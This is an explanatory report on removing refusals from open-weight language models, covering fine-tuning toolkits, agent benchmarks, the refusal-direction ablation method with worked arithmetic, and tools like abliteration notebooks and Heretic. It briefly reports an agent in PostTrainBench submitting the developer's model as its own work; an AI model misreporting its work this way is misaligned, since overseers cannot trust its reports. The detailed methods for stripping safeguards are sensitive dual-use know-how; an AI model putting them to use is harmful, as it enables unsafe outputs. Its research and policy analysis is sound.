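In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 got through a series of faults similar to those Hartford had needed friends to get through. It was trying to improve the programming ability of a Google model with 4 billion weights, which at first solved none of the problems. The agent collected about 203,000 examples and started training, but the job ran out of time after nearly six hours, with 38% of it done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time the training finished, but the model would not load because a file was missing. The agent worked out which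 one and downloaded it. After nine hours and twenty minutes, the model solved 37.3% of the problems. The agent had cost $4.62 to use, and the GPU would have added about $30 at most.

Overall, though, the agents fell well short of experts. The untrained models scored 7.5% on average, models trained by the best agent scored 23.2%, and the developers' own finished versions scored 51.1%. Rank and colleagues expect reaching around 30% to be fairly easy, since much of the gain comes from teaching a model to format its answers correctly. Agents did better when the target was narrow. One trained the Google model to 89% on a test of calling other software correctly, while Google's own version, which also had to handle many other tasks, scored 67%.

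Removing refusals is also a narrow task that requires no new abilities from the model. An agent that does well on *PostTrainBench* could therefore probably manage the technical side, but Rank and colleagues did not test this, and an agent from a closed developer may refuse to help.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, found something similar with a system in which one agent plans experiments and another runs them on a GPU cluster. The system outperformed expert-designed training recipes on several of its ten fine-tuning tasks. It typically tried three to five versions of each experiment at once, using far more computing power than a hobbyist would have.

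Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, tested whether a toolkit helps an agent as it helps a person. Agents that wrote their own training code made mistakes a beginner might make, such as using the wrong chat template, so the team gave them written procedures for each stage of the work and made them train with LLaMA-Factory. The average *PostTrainBench* score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4 as the agent, and rose more, from 12.1 to 19.6, with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

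The team also removed the procedures one at a time, using one of the four base models. Without the procedure that covered training, the score fell from 32.6 to 20.2. This drop is not a reliable measure of LLaMA-Factory's value, because an agent with no procedures at all scored 26.7, higher than the agent missing only that one. Training commands also failed about as often with the procedure as without it, in roughly 7% of cases. The next stage got worse because the agent lost track of where it had put its finished models. The experiment is decent evidence that fixed procedures help, but it is a poor guide to how much any one of them contributes.

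By November 2026 the scores were higher, and open-weight models could do the work too. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, measured 36.4 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when it was given the *AutoTrainess* procedures and some datasets downloaded in advance. They also trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on records of successful runs, which raised its score from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5. But they still had to discard many runs by leading models because of the same few errors. Agents set the end-of-answer marker wrongly, so the trained model didn't stop at the end of its answer. They also tried one training recipe after another without checking what the model got wrong, or failed to submit the model in the required format.

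These benchmarks all measure how much a model improved. A risk assessor would want to know how often an agent completes an ordinary job for someone who already has a dataset, which the benchmarks do not directly measure. That success rate is probably higher than the scores suggest, because finding good data was a large part of the benchmark tasks.

### What the toolkits leave to the user

The toolkits and agents have reduced the need for programming more than for any of the other five inputs that removal requires. They have also cut the hardware needed for small models to what many people own or can borrow for free. Fine-tuning never required much understanding of the method, and a form with defaults means it requires even less.

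Large models still require expensive hardware. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, argues that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because it needs so much computing power. Removing refusals is a far smaller job. Still, software can divide a model among eight GPUs, but someone has to pay for them, and that person will want to get the settings right the first time.

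The toolkits do not supply harmful examples, so the user has to provide a dataset to name in the form. Choosing even the small set that Yang and colleagues used took work and judgement, and Volkov avoided that work only by reusing private data. Unsloth's tool for building datasets out of documents makes the formatting easier, but the user still has to judge which examples will work. The data was one of several requirements in 2023, but it may be most of the work for someone using a form in 2026.

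The toolkits also don't show the user whether the safeguards are gone or what else the model has lost. The graph that LlamaBoard draws during training shows how closely the model is imitating the examples, but a model can imitate a hundred examples perfectly while getting worse at everything else. LLaMA-Factory includes some standard tests of knowledge, which would catch serious damage if the user ran them and knew what score to expect. An agent can run the tests itself, but somebody has to check its work, and a novice could easily accept a misleading result. In one experiment with *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system for improving small models, a model's accuracy seemed to fall to 11% because the agent had tested it without the instructions the model was supposed to receive. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent whose training had produced only garbage submitted the developer's finished model as its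 own work.

Users who mean no harm can also weaken a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless data, such as the Alpaca dataset, can have this effect. LLaMA-Factory accepts data in Alpaca's format, and the evaluation features that Zheng and colleagues describe are tests of knowledge, measures of text similarity, and a chat window. A teacher who fine-tuned a model through the form would probably not notice that it had become less safe unless they happened to ask it for something dangerous.

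Zheng and colleagues write that users must obey the licence of whatever model they fine-tune, "thus preventing from any potential misuse". A licence gives the model's developer grounds for complaint, but it can't stop someone training a model at home, and the toolkit's own Apache licence does not restrict what people use it for. It is hard to see what else the team could have done in the software, since a filter for harmful datasets would be a few lines of open code that anyone could delete.

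The figures that toolkit makers publish can't show what share of use is for removing safeguards. Stars and installs measure interest in a program for any purpose. The thousands of stripped models that Casper and colleagues found show that the practice is common, but the total doesn't show which software made them or how many ordinary models the same software made. Many models on Hugging Face are labeled as made with LLaMA-Factory, so a researcher could test a sample of them for refusals and roughly estimate the share for that toolkit. The estimate would miss models that were never uploaded, and the researcher would have to separate models whose makers removed the refusals on purpose from those that lost them by accident.

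## From a research post to community notebooks, April to July 2024

Even with a toolkit to do the programming, fine-tuning away a model's refusals meant finding or writing harmful questions and answers and training the model on them. On 27 April 2024, Andy Arditi posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* to the AI Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss work in progress. The post came out of a mentoring programme for AI safety research and was mainly about how refusal works inside a model. As a by-product, it gave a way to remove refusals that needed no answers and no training. Three months later, a search of Hugging Face found about 500 edited models.

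### The search for a refusal circuit

Researchers who study the insides of language models often look for circuits, small sets of a model's parts that together produce some behaviour. Arditi and his co-authors began by looking for the refusal circuit and, according to the post, found its rough outlines but learned little from them. They suggest in a footnote that there may not have been much of a circuit to find, because refusal comes entirely from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning doesn't seem to build new mechanisms in a model. It mostly nudges the activations toward states that produce the behaviour the developer wants.

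The researchers turned from the model's parts to its activations. They now hypothesized that very different harmful requests, such as one for a bomb and one for a phishing email, make the model represent the same thing, roughly "should refuse", and that this representation makes it write a refusal. If all refusals depend on this one representation, erasing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse innocent ones. They tested both predictions.

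### From two averages to a direction

The researchers ran each model on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations. They then averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. The subtraction cancels out much of what the model represents in both sets, such as the fact that the text is in English and asks for something. It leaves mostly whatever distinguishes the requests the model refuses from the ones it answers.

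Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the average for harmful requests is (4, 5) and the average for harmless ones is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5 by Pythagoras's theorem. Dividing the difference by its length gives the refusal direction, r = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way but has a length of 1.

To erase the direction from an activation, a, the software measures how much of a lies along r and subtracts that much of r:

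a′ = a − (a · r) r

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For an activation of (2, 1) and a refusal direction of (0.6, 0.8), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction, (1.2, 1.6), from the activation leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along the refusal direction, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The part of the original activation at right angles to that direction is unchanged.

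Erasing the direction from the two averages shows why this might stop refusals. The harmful average, (4, 5), has 6.4 units along the direction, and the harmless average, (1, 1), has 1.4. After erasure both become (0.16, −0.12), so the two sets no longer differ on average, though individual requests still differ in many ways.

To add the direction instead, the researchers took the activations for a harmless request and raised the amount along r to the average for harmful requests. In the example, raising (1, 1) from 1.4 units to 6.4 means adding five times r, or (3, 4). The result is (4, 5), the harmful average.

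In a real model, each layer has its own difference, so the procedure produces a list of candidate directions. The researchers tested the candidates on other harmful requests and kept the one that worked best. They then erased it at every layer so that no layer could add it back.

Erasing a direction this way requires changing the model's calculations every time it runs. Arditi found that a single edit to the weights has the same effect permanently. Each layer adds its output to the running list of activations. The edit changes the weights so that nothing a layer adds has a component along r. The edited model is an ordinary file that runs without special software.

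This method needed harmful requests but, unlike fine-tuning, not harmful answers, which are much harder to obtain. It involved no training, so its memory needs were closer to those of running the model. But at first it took more understanding and programming than fine-tuning. Axolotl users could do a lot without knowing what an activation was, while anyone working from the post's description had to write code that worked with the model's internals.

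### What the edit did to 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) released the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, as a preprint on 17 June, and it later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They report the same finding for 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that they could remove to stop the model from refusing harmful instructions, or add to make it refuse harmless ones.

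In the April post, the researchers tested the models before and after the edit on 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. Each answer got two scores. The refusal score was 1 if the answer contained a stock phrase such as an apology, and 0 otherwise. For the safety score, Meta's Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify text, labelled the answer safe or unsafe. The edit substantially reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers across model families of different sizes and from different developers.

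The second score addressed the weakness in Volkov's measure, which might count gibberish as compliance. Llama Guard would presumably classify gibberish as safe, so an answer that contains no refusal and is rated unsafe is probably a genuine attempt at the task. Neither score measures whether the answer's instructions would work.

In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while the models answered 128 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the models began to refuse them. Google's Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning, calling this "unethical and potentially harmful", and warned against using gamification in education or any other setting that involves learning. These refusals are good evidence that erasing the direction did not stop refusals merely by damaging the models, since such damage would not explain why adding the direction causes them.

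Arditi and colleagues describe the method's effect on other capabilities as minimal. In December 2026, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues reported in *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* that it still removed refusals from four newer open-weight model families and left general knowledge largely intact.

Parts of the method were older than the post, and the researchers added a section on earlier work the next day, after a discussion in the comments. In 2023 Zou and colleagues had added a "harmfulness" direction to the model Vicuna 13B and raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues had extracted a refusal direction from multiple-choice questions, which changed the option the model chose but didn't get it to comply when it wrote its own answer. The general idea had therefore been public for months, but specialists had still not made it remove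 refusals reliably, and in early 2024 the work required a researcher, the top tier of expertise.

The researchers used the name "refusal direction" for convenience and said the direction might instead represent harm or danger, or something people have no name for. They also weren't sure that the finding would hold for larger models or different training methods.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, summarizes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including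 those made for safety and those made because the model lacks some ability. It finds that their directions differ, but that steering a model along any of them has much the same effect. The 2024 account was therefore wrong in its details but still good enough for someone who only wanted to remove refusals.

### The first edited models

Arditi published a demonstration notebook with the post, so people no longer had to turn a description and some formulas into working code. They still had to understand the notebook well enough to adapt it to another model and save the result. The notebook ran on Colab, a Google service that lends out GPUs, so people working with small models didn't need a GPU of their own.

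FailSpy, a developer known only by that pseudonym, did the most to turn the demonstration into something other people could use. Featherless (2024), a company that hosts open-weight models, dates FailSpy's edited version of Llama 3 70B to 7 May, ten days after the post. In another listing, Featherless (2024) dates an earlier model, a Llama 3 8B edited by a group called EdgerunnersArchive, to 6 May. Its name marks it as a third version, so the group had probably started some days before. These dates are second-hand, but the method almost certainly reached people outside the research team less than two weeks after the post.

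With the 70-billion-weight model, FailSpy also published the refusal direction as a separate small file, and a notebook for applying it. Someone who already had Meta's original could use these to make the same edit without collecting any requests, and with little judgement because there were no candidate directions to compare, though downloading the finished model was simpler still.

In the model card for a smaller edited model, based on Llama 3 8B, FailSpy warns that it has not been tested extensively, that it may still refuse or lecture the user about ethics, and that it may have "interesting quirks", which users are asked to report. FailSpy calls the edit "the most primitive way to use ablation" and invites others to improve on it. Judging the result had not become any easier, and FailSpy left it to the people who downloaded the model, most of whom could compare it with the original only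 by chatting to both.

FailSpy also gave the method its usual name. Arditi and his co-authors wrote of "ablating" a direction, a term researchers use for removing part of a system to see what changes. FailSpy labelled the edited models "abliterated", apparently a blend of "ablated" and "obliterated". Some people called such models "orthogonalized", after the mathematical operation, but "abliterated" was easier to remember. The name also distinguished these models from "uncensored" ones like Hartford's, which were trained on filtered data.

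By mid-June FailSpy had also written a library. Users could write a short program that called its ready-made functions instead of editing the code in a notebook, so the job took even less understanding and programming.

### Labonne's guide

On 13 June Maxime Labonne, who publishes a free course on language models, explained the method to a wider audience in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* (Labonne, 2024). The guide covered the theory in a few paragraphs and then went through the code, with a notebook that readers could open in Colab. Labonne had adapted and simplified FailSpy's notebook, which FailSpy had adapted from Arditi's. The guide came out four days before the preprint, so people could learn to use the method before they could read the full evidence for it.

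The guide mainly removed the need to understand the research. Readers of the April post had to cope with terms from a specialised branch of machine learning, while Labonne explained the same ideas in language familiar to people who already ran and modified models at home. He also packaged the harmful and harmless requests as two ready-made datasets, so his readers did not have to find any data. Eight months earlier, Yang and colleagues had needed to build and check their own dataset.

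Labonne recommended FailSpy's library to readers who were less interested in the details. He also pointed out that the method has uses unrelated to safety. FailSpy, for example, had used it to give a model a melancholy way of talking.

The best figure for the method's spread by then comes from *Abliterating Refusal and Code LLMs* (2024), an article posted on Hugging Face's community blog on 26 July. A search for "abliterated" or "orthogonalized" models found about 500, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi. However, a search by name counts uploads, and one edited model can appear many times in different sizes and formats. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) sorted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories linked to the removal of safeguards by any method, and classed about two-thirds as compressed copies and only 28% as original uncensored models. If the mix was similar in July 2024,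 the 500 uploads came from about 140 separate edits, and a few people probably made many of those. That is still fast for a method three months old, but it doesn't mean that 500 people had learned to use it.

### What people still had to do themselves

Labonne's notebook left the choice of refusal direction to the reader. It applied each of 20 candidates in turn, had the model answer four harmful requests with each, and discarded answers that contained an obvious refusal. The reader then had to read the remaining answers, up to 80 short ones, and pick a candidate that had worked on all four requests. If none had, Labonne suggested changing various parts of the procedure and trying again. A beginner might not know where to start with that, though someone familiar with how models behave might do it quickly. Heretic, a later tool, chooses the direction automatically.

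Arditi and his co-authors had chosen their directions by scoring candidates on a separate set of requests, so the popular version of the method was cruder in this respect. Four requests are also very few, and a direction that works on all of them may fail on a different kind of request. Reading short answers to harmful requests does not show whether the model can still do arithmetic.

The software worked with only some models. Both FailSpy and Labonne relied on TransformerLens, a library that researchers use to observe and alter activations. It supported a fixed list of models, which didn't include Labonne's. He used FailSpy's workaround, loading the model under the name of the official Llama 3 model whose design it shared. TransformerLens also stores weights in its own format, so the notebook had to convert the edited model back before ordinary software could run it. A model with a new design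 would have needed new code for both steps, and users would have had to wait for someone in the machine-learning engineer's tier to write it.

*Abliterating Refusal and Code LLMs* describes an attempt to follow the notebook on a different model, CodeLlama, which Meta had released in August 2023. The writer evidently knew a fair amount about code-writing models but got "only partway there". The edited model answered some requests that the original refused, but it still wouldn't give instructions for recording a person's keystrokes. Doubling the strength of the edit didn't help, because the model then repeated itself or answered coding questions in prose. The writer had also complicated the attempt by forgetting that CodeLlama, which belongs to the Llama 2 generation, uses a different chat template from Llama 3. This is a single case, and a more experienced person might have fixed the problem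 in an afternoon. But it is one of the few accounts from this period by somebody who was neither a researcher on the project nor a tool-maker.

The last manual step was repairing the model, which was also the most expensive. Labonne tested his model before and after the edit on two collections of benchmarks, and its scores fell on every benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with the minimal effect that Arditi and colleagues report. The model may explain the difference, because Labonne had used a merger of many versions of Llama 3 8B, which could be more fragile than a developer's own release. The choice of direction may also matter. Arditi and colleagues selected theirs more carefully, and a direction picked by eye can easily include other things the model needs.

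Labonne trained the edited model further to recover the lost quality. He judged that conventional fine-tuning would probably damage it more, so he used a lighter method that shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the better one. The training took 6 hours and 45 minutes on six GPUs, or about 40 GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues had needed one GPU-hour to remove refusals by fine-tuning. The model regained most of its quality, except on school mathematics, the subject in which Volkov's fine-tuned models had lost the most. Labonne called the finished model fully uncensored but gave no refusal rate from before or after the further training.

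Abliteration's great attraction was that it needed no training, but Labonne's process ended with a long training run. He used a version of Axolotl, so the fine-tuning toolkits were useful here too, but his readers would have needed several GPUs and some knowledge of training to copy him. Anyone content with a slightly worse model could skip this stage, and many users probably did. A hobbyist who could run another person's notebook and change a few lines had a good chance of completing the earlier steps with Llama 3 8B. Someone who had never edited code would probably have got stuck at the first error, or at the page of candidate answers.

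### The argument over publishing the method

Arditi and his co-authors discussed in the post whether they should publish a new way to strip a model's safeguards, and concluded that "we don't view disclosure of our methodology as introducing new risk". Earlier work had already shown that anyone could fine-tune safeguards away cheaply, and the base versions of all the models they tested, which had never had safety training, were public. They also saw benefits in showing how brittle safety training was, which they hoped would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage work on better methods.

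The point about fine-tuning is sound for determined attackers. Lermen and colleagues had stripped the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model for under $200 six months earlier, so a person with the skill and motive gained some convenience in April 2024 but no new ability. The point is less convincing for everybody else. The post calls the new method "even simpler and cheaper", and the paper's abstract describes it as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. A simpler method usually attracts more users. It adds risk unless the people put off by fine-tuning were few or harmless, or could get a stripped model from somebody else anyway.

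The last of these is the best defence of publication, because one competent person can strip a model and upload it for everyone. One of the project's supervisors reasoned this way at the time, but later admitted he had been wrong about the demand. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted a stripped model would fine-tune one, but many people took up the new method because it was easier and cheaper, and because others wrote good libraries and tutorials for it. He still thinks stripped models would have been available either way and that publication made no great difference to the supply.

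He may well be right, and it would be hard to prove him wrong, because nobody can count the models that people would have fine-tuned if the post had never appeared. But the 500 uploads suggest that the method increased the number and variety of stripped models, even if older methods could in principle have produced each one. The variety matters to users who want a particular model in a size their computer can run.

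The argument from base models is weaker. A base model won't reliably refuse requests, but a user would have to train it to hold a conversation or follow instructions reliably. An abliterated chat model keeps the training that made the original useful, which is largely why people edited chat models when the base versions were free to download.

One benefit of the post was that it became a well-known demonstration that safety training is fragile, but not all developers responded publicly. *Abliterating Refusal and Code LLMs* remarks that Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, published in July 2024, doesn't mention the method, though by then hundreds of edited models were online, many of them versions of Meta's own models.

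By 2026 the argument was more about the models made with the method than about the method itself. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker for *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was very different from giving stripped models to anyone who wanted them. The same article, discussing whether Hugging Face should allow such models, quotes Arditi as feeling "a bit torn". He sounds less sure than he and his co-authors did in 2024, though whether a website should host edited models is a different question from whether researchers should have explained how to make them.

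## Automating the expert's choices, late 2024 to 2025

Readers of Labonne's notebook had to choose a refusal direction, check that the edited model worked and repair any damage themselves. FailSpy's library shortened the code for these jobs. In its readme, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *abliterator.py* page, FailSpy offers to save people time in "performing and measuring experiments", so they still had to run the experiments and decide which result was best. By the end of 2025, a program called Heretic had automated these decisions.

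### More models, less memory and less damage

The scripts that appeared in between mostly solved practical problems. FailSpy's library worked only with models that TransformerLens supported, and "unfortunately they are not a lot", the developer of a newer tool, ErisForge, wrote in *Show HN* (2025), a January discussion on the forum Hacker News. ErisForge doesn't need TransformerLens because it attaches its own code to a model's layers.

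DECCP, a tool first made to remove political censorship from Chinese models, reduced the GPU memory needed by compressing the model to four bits per weight and processing it in pieces. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) reports that DECCP needs less than 8 GB, while tools that work at full precision need 16 to 24 GB.

In *Projected Abliteration*, Jim Lai (2025) tried to reduce the damage from the usual edit, which he reported left Google's Gemma 3 12B unable to write grammatical sentences. A few extremely large activations were hiding the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, so Lai limited their size. He also removed the part of the refusal direction that overlapped with the harmless average, because erasing that part from the model seemed likely to spoil ordinary answers. The edited model stayed coherent and complied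 with harmful test requests, though it still added warnings.

Lai's method took more expertise than Labonne's notebook. He found a suitable limit for the activations by trial and error, and he chose which layers to edit from his knowledge of how Gemma 3 arranges them. Some scripts chose a layer by a fixed rule, such as taking the one where the refusal direction was longest, but such a rule picks the same layer whether or not the edited model works. Reviewing these early methods in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) notes that their results depended on a layer and a strength chosen by hand.

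A developer who was building a "generic abliteration engine" that looked for good edits automatically commented under Lai's article. He had tried Lai's idea in the engine that day, and the search had ended with slightly worse scores. The commenter was almost certainly Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the author of Heretic, because the engine he described works the same way as Heretic.

### A search in place of trial and error

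Weidmann opened Heretic's public repository on 21 September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and nine days later it had one star on GitHub. The first release must have come out after Lai's article of 25 October, which it credits. Young had tested the tool by December. By the middle of 2026, Heretic had about 25,000 stars, roughly as many as LLaMA-Factory had when its makers described it in 2024.

Heretic finds one candidate direction for each layer, as the 2024 notebooks did, but it automates the choice of which direction to erase, in which layers, and how completely in each. A person using a notebook would make an edit, read some answers, adjust the edit and try again. Heretic makes a trial edit, measures the result, and uses the measurements from all its attempts so far to choose the next edit.

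The tool chooses using a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a standard method for tuning machine-learning programs, which Weidmann took from a free library called Optuna. The estimator first tries some more or less random combinations and sorts them into better and worse. It then favours new combinations that resemble the better ones, and repeats the sorting as results come in. It uses no information about what refusal is or how language models work, and would tune a handwriting-recognition program in the same way.

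Weidmann (2025) built some of his own experience into *Heretic*. He writes that edits to one part of each layer tend to do more damage than edits to another, so he lets the search treat the two parts separately. The search can also blend the directions from two neighbouring layers, which gives it many more candidates than the 20 that Labonne's readers compared, and more than most people would have had the patience to test by hand.

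### The two numbers it keeps low

Heretic's automatic search uses two scores. One is the number of refusals among the edited model's answers to harmful requests. The program finds refusals by looking for stock phrases, as Arditi and his co-authors did, but it omits their second check, for whether the answers were unsafe.

The other number measures how much the edit has changed the model's response to harmless requests. Heretic compares the two models' probabilities for the first token of an answer, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

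D = Σ P(i) × ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

Here P(i) is the probability that the original model gives to token i, Q(i) is the probability that the edited model gives it, and Σ means adding up over all tokens. If the two models give identical probabilities, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. The divergence grows as the probabilities move further apart, and differences on tokens that the original model rated likely count most. The program averages the result over many harmless requests.

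Suppose the answer to a question can start with only two tokens, "Yes" and "No", and the original model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the edited model gives them 66% and 34%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.66) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.34), or 0.279 − 0.122, which is about 0.16.

The search needs both numbers because either one alone is easy to reduce to zero. An unedited model has no divergence but refuses as often as ever, and a model too damaged to write sentences produces no refusals. Heretic looks for edits that remove many refusals while keeping divergence small.

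Weidmann published results for Gemma 3 12B, the model Lai had so much trouble with. He compared Heretic's edit with two by other people, including Labonne. The last column of the table expresses each divergence in terms of the two-token example, to give a sense of its size.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Refusals in 100 harmful requests | KL divergence | Probability of "Yes" in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
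| Original | 97 | 0 | 90% |
| Heretic's edit | 3 | 0.16 | 66% |
| An earlier edit | 3 | 0.45 | 45% |
| Labonne's earlier edit | 3 | 1.04 | just under 23% |

All three edits left the same number of refusals, so the comparison of divergence is fair in that respect, and Heretic includes the code to repeat it. Weidmann concludes that an unsupervised run can rival the work of human experts. But the table covers one model, which he chose, and Heretic had searched for an edit that scored well on both refusals and divergence. The other two editors may have had different aims, such as answers they liked reading. The table shows that the search works, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting model is better.

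### Is a command line really enough?

Weidmann writes that "anyone who knows how to run a command-line program" can use Heretic, without understanding a model's internals. That would include people with less expertise than the hobbyists who could use Labonne's notebook, such as a school network administrator who has never trained a model.

The claim is mostly convincing for moderately sized models. The user names a model and doesn't have to write code, find example requests or choose settings. The program also tests the GPU to set how much work it gets at once. An edit of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 45 minutes on an RTX 3090, a gaming card. Heretic also does without the long training run that Labonne used to repair his model, because it searches for an edit that needs no repair.

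Installation is harder than the claim suggests. Users need suitable versions of Python and of PyTorch, the library that does the calculations, and the right version of PyTorch depends on their hardware. Weidmann withdrew the first release, version 1.0.0, from Python's public software index, giving the reason as "Broken". Early users might have had to understand an error message or wait for the next version. Nobody seems to have tested how many network administrators can use Heretic successfully, so the evidence for the skill claim is Weidmann's word and the tool's popularity.

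Weidmann, whose online name is p-e-w, at one point counted on the *Heretic* page well over 1,000 models that other people had made with the tool and published. A later version of the page raised the count to well over 3,000. Both figures count uploads, so they have the same weakness as the figure of 500 models from July 2024. Heretic also makes publishing easy by offering to upload the finished model to Hugging Face.

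### Four tools on sixteen models

Young's December 2025 comparison is more independent evidence. It covers four tools (Heretic, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's library) and 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Young ran each tool on what the paper calls its recommended default settings. A novice would probably also accept the defaults, so the comparison is a better guide to what a novice would get than the worst-case tests that developers run before a release. But it doesn't show whether a novice could get the tools working, because Young is a university researcher and used data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

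Heretic handled all 16 models, DECCP 11, ErisForge 9 and FailSpy's library 5. The low figure for FailSpy's library confirms the complaint about TransformerLens, which did not support ten of the models. The figures for DECCP and ErisForge understate what those tools could handle, because Young did not try them on every model. Most of the models missing from DECCP's total were never tried with it.

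Heretic's perfect score is also doubtful. One of the 16 models, Falcon-Mamba, is a state-space model, a different design from the transformers that most chatbots use. According to Weidmann's own page, Heretic does not support such models. Young records a success for Falcon-Mamba but gives no refusal count or divergence, so the program may have finished without making a useful edit. Fifteen out of 16 would still be a large improvement on five.

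DECCP makes a single edit, which took about two minutes. Heretic makes and tests dozens of edits, which took between 33 and 109 minutes on the eight models for which Young gives times. This search takes computing time but very little of the user's attention, since they can do something else while it runs.

Heretic left those eight models refusing between 2 and 54 of 100 requests, so Weidmann's result of 3 for Gemma was close to the best that a user could expect. The default run on StableLM 2 12B left 54 refusals and a divergence of 1.6, which means the model had changed a great deal without becoming very compliant. Across the eight models, those with higher divergence also tended to refuse more requests.

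The lowest count, 2, came from Zephyr 7B, whose makers had trained it without particular attention to safety. Young doesn't report how often the original models refused, so Zephyr may have had few refusals to remove.

### Damage to mathematics

Young also tested some of the edited models on general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. Only three models had scores from both before and after editing, and FailSpy's library was not included in this comparison. Scores for knowledge and common sense never fell by more than 1.6 percentage points. The largest gain and the largest loss in mathematics both came from Yi-1.5-9B, which gained 1.51 points when edited with DECCP and lost 18.81 when edited with Heretic.

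The gain is small enough to be chance, since each of the two scores has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Yi's drop from 71% of the problems solved before Heretic's edit to 52% afterwards is far too large to be chance. Volkov's and Labonne's models had also lost the most in mathematics. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may depend on some of the same mechanisms in the model. Another possibility is that long calculations are easier to disrupt, because one wrong step ruins the answer.

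Neither DECCP nor ErisForge lowered a mathematics score by as much as one point, but this does not show that the faster tools are better. Young gives refusal counts only for Heretic, so the models from the other tools may have kept their abilities because those tools removed fewer refusals. It is also not certain which project DECCP refers to, because Young's reference for it is a project called llm-abliteration, while Weidmann's list of earlier tools links to a different project under the name deccp. Young acknowledges that every result comes from a single run.

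The results are more informative about KL divergence. These are the three models after Heretic's edit:

| Model | KL divergence | Mathematics before | Mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | 44.6% | 40.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.248 | 70.9% | 52.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | 48.5% | 48.4% |

A low divergence doesn't guarantee an undamaged model. DeepSeek had the lowest divergence of all eight models, which counts as excellent by Young's own rule of thumb (anything below 0.1), but it lost more than four points. Mistral had the highest divergence of the three models compared here and lost almost nothing. Three models are too few to establish how divergence relates to damage.

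This is probably because the measure covers only the first token of each answer. An edited model can begin a math solution exactly as the original would and still make a mistake four lines later. Divergence also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change, so a model that has become friendlier could have the same score as one that has become less capable.

### What the refusal count misses

The refusal count can also mistake answers that carry a warning for refusals. Young compared this phrase count with a classifier, a small model trained to tell the two apart, on 900 responses that six edited models gave to harmful requests. The models answered 72.2% of the requests according to the phrase count and 95.7% according to the classifier.

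Most of the disagreement came from answers that included a disclaimer and then did what the user had asked. The phrase list contained words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which appear in plenty of answers that aren't refusals. It flagged about 250 of the 900 answers as refusals, and the classifier classified only 28 of those as refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, the phrase list flagged half the answers and the classifier flagged none.

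Young then removed the general safety words from the list. The total was almost right, at 96.8% answered, but the shorter list missed most of the answers that the classifier labeled as refusals, and most of the answers it did flag were not labeled as refusals by the classifier. A user who saw only the total would have thought the count was accurate.

The count can also overstate compliance. A model counts as compliant if it changes the subject, refuses in words that are not on the list, or writes nonsense. Testing Heretic 2.0 a year later, Young found that phrase counts and an automatic judge differed by an average of seven points per model, with the phrase count sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The classifier and the judge can make mistakes too.

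These errors affect the edit as well as the report on it, because the search uses the count to choose among edits. If a trial edit produces a model that answers everything but adds a warning, the program may score it as a failure and move on to a heavier edit that does more damage. It may also settle on an edit that removes the apologies but leaves the answers useless. A person reading the answers would quickly notice either problem.

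Labonne's readers had to go through their model's answers themselves, which was tedious, but they at least saw what it wrote. A Heretic user can start the program, come back an hour later and save the result without reading any of the model's answers. They will have two numbers that are more precise than anything Labonne's readers had, but a beginner could easily take 3 refusals and a divergence of 0.16 to mean that the model is 97% unlocked and almost undamaged.

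Weidmann's page warns that metrics and benchmarks are "no substitute for human evaluation", a warning he added after publishing version 1.0.0. As human evaluation, he offers three enthusiastic comments from people who had used the edited models. Heretic lets users chat with a model before saving it, which would reveal gibberish but probably not Yi's 19-point loss in mathematics, since Yi still got more than half the problems right.

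Later versions of Heretic can also run standard benchmarks when they finish. A beginner can therefore check the edited model properly, if they know to run the benchmarks on the original model too and are willing to wait. Young estimates that a full set of benchmarks for a 7-billion-weight model takes four to six GPU-hours, several times as long as Heretic usually takes to edit it.

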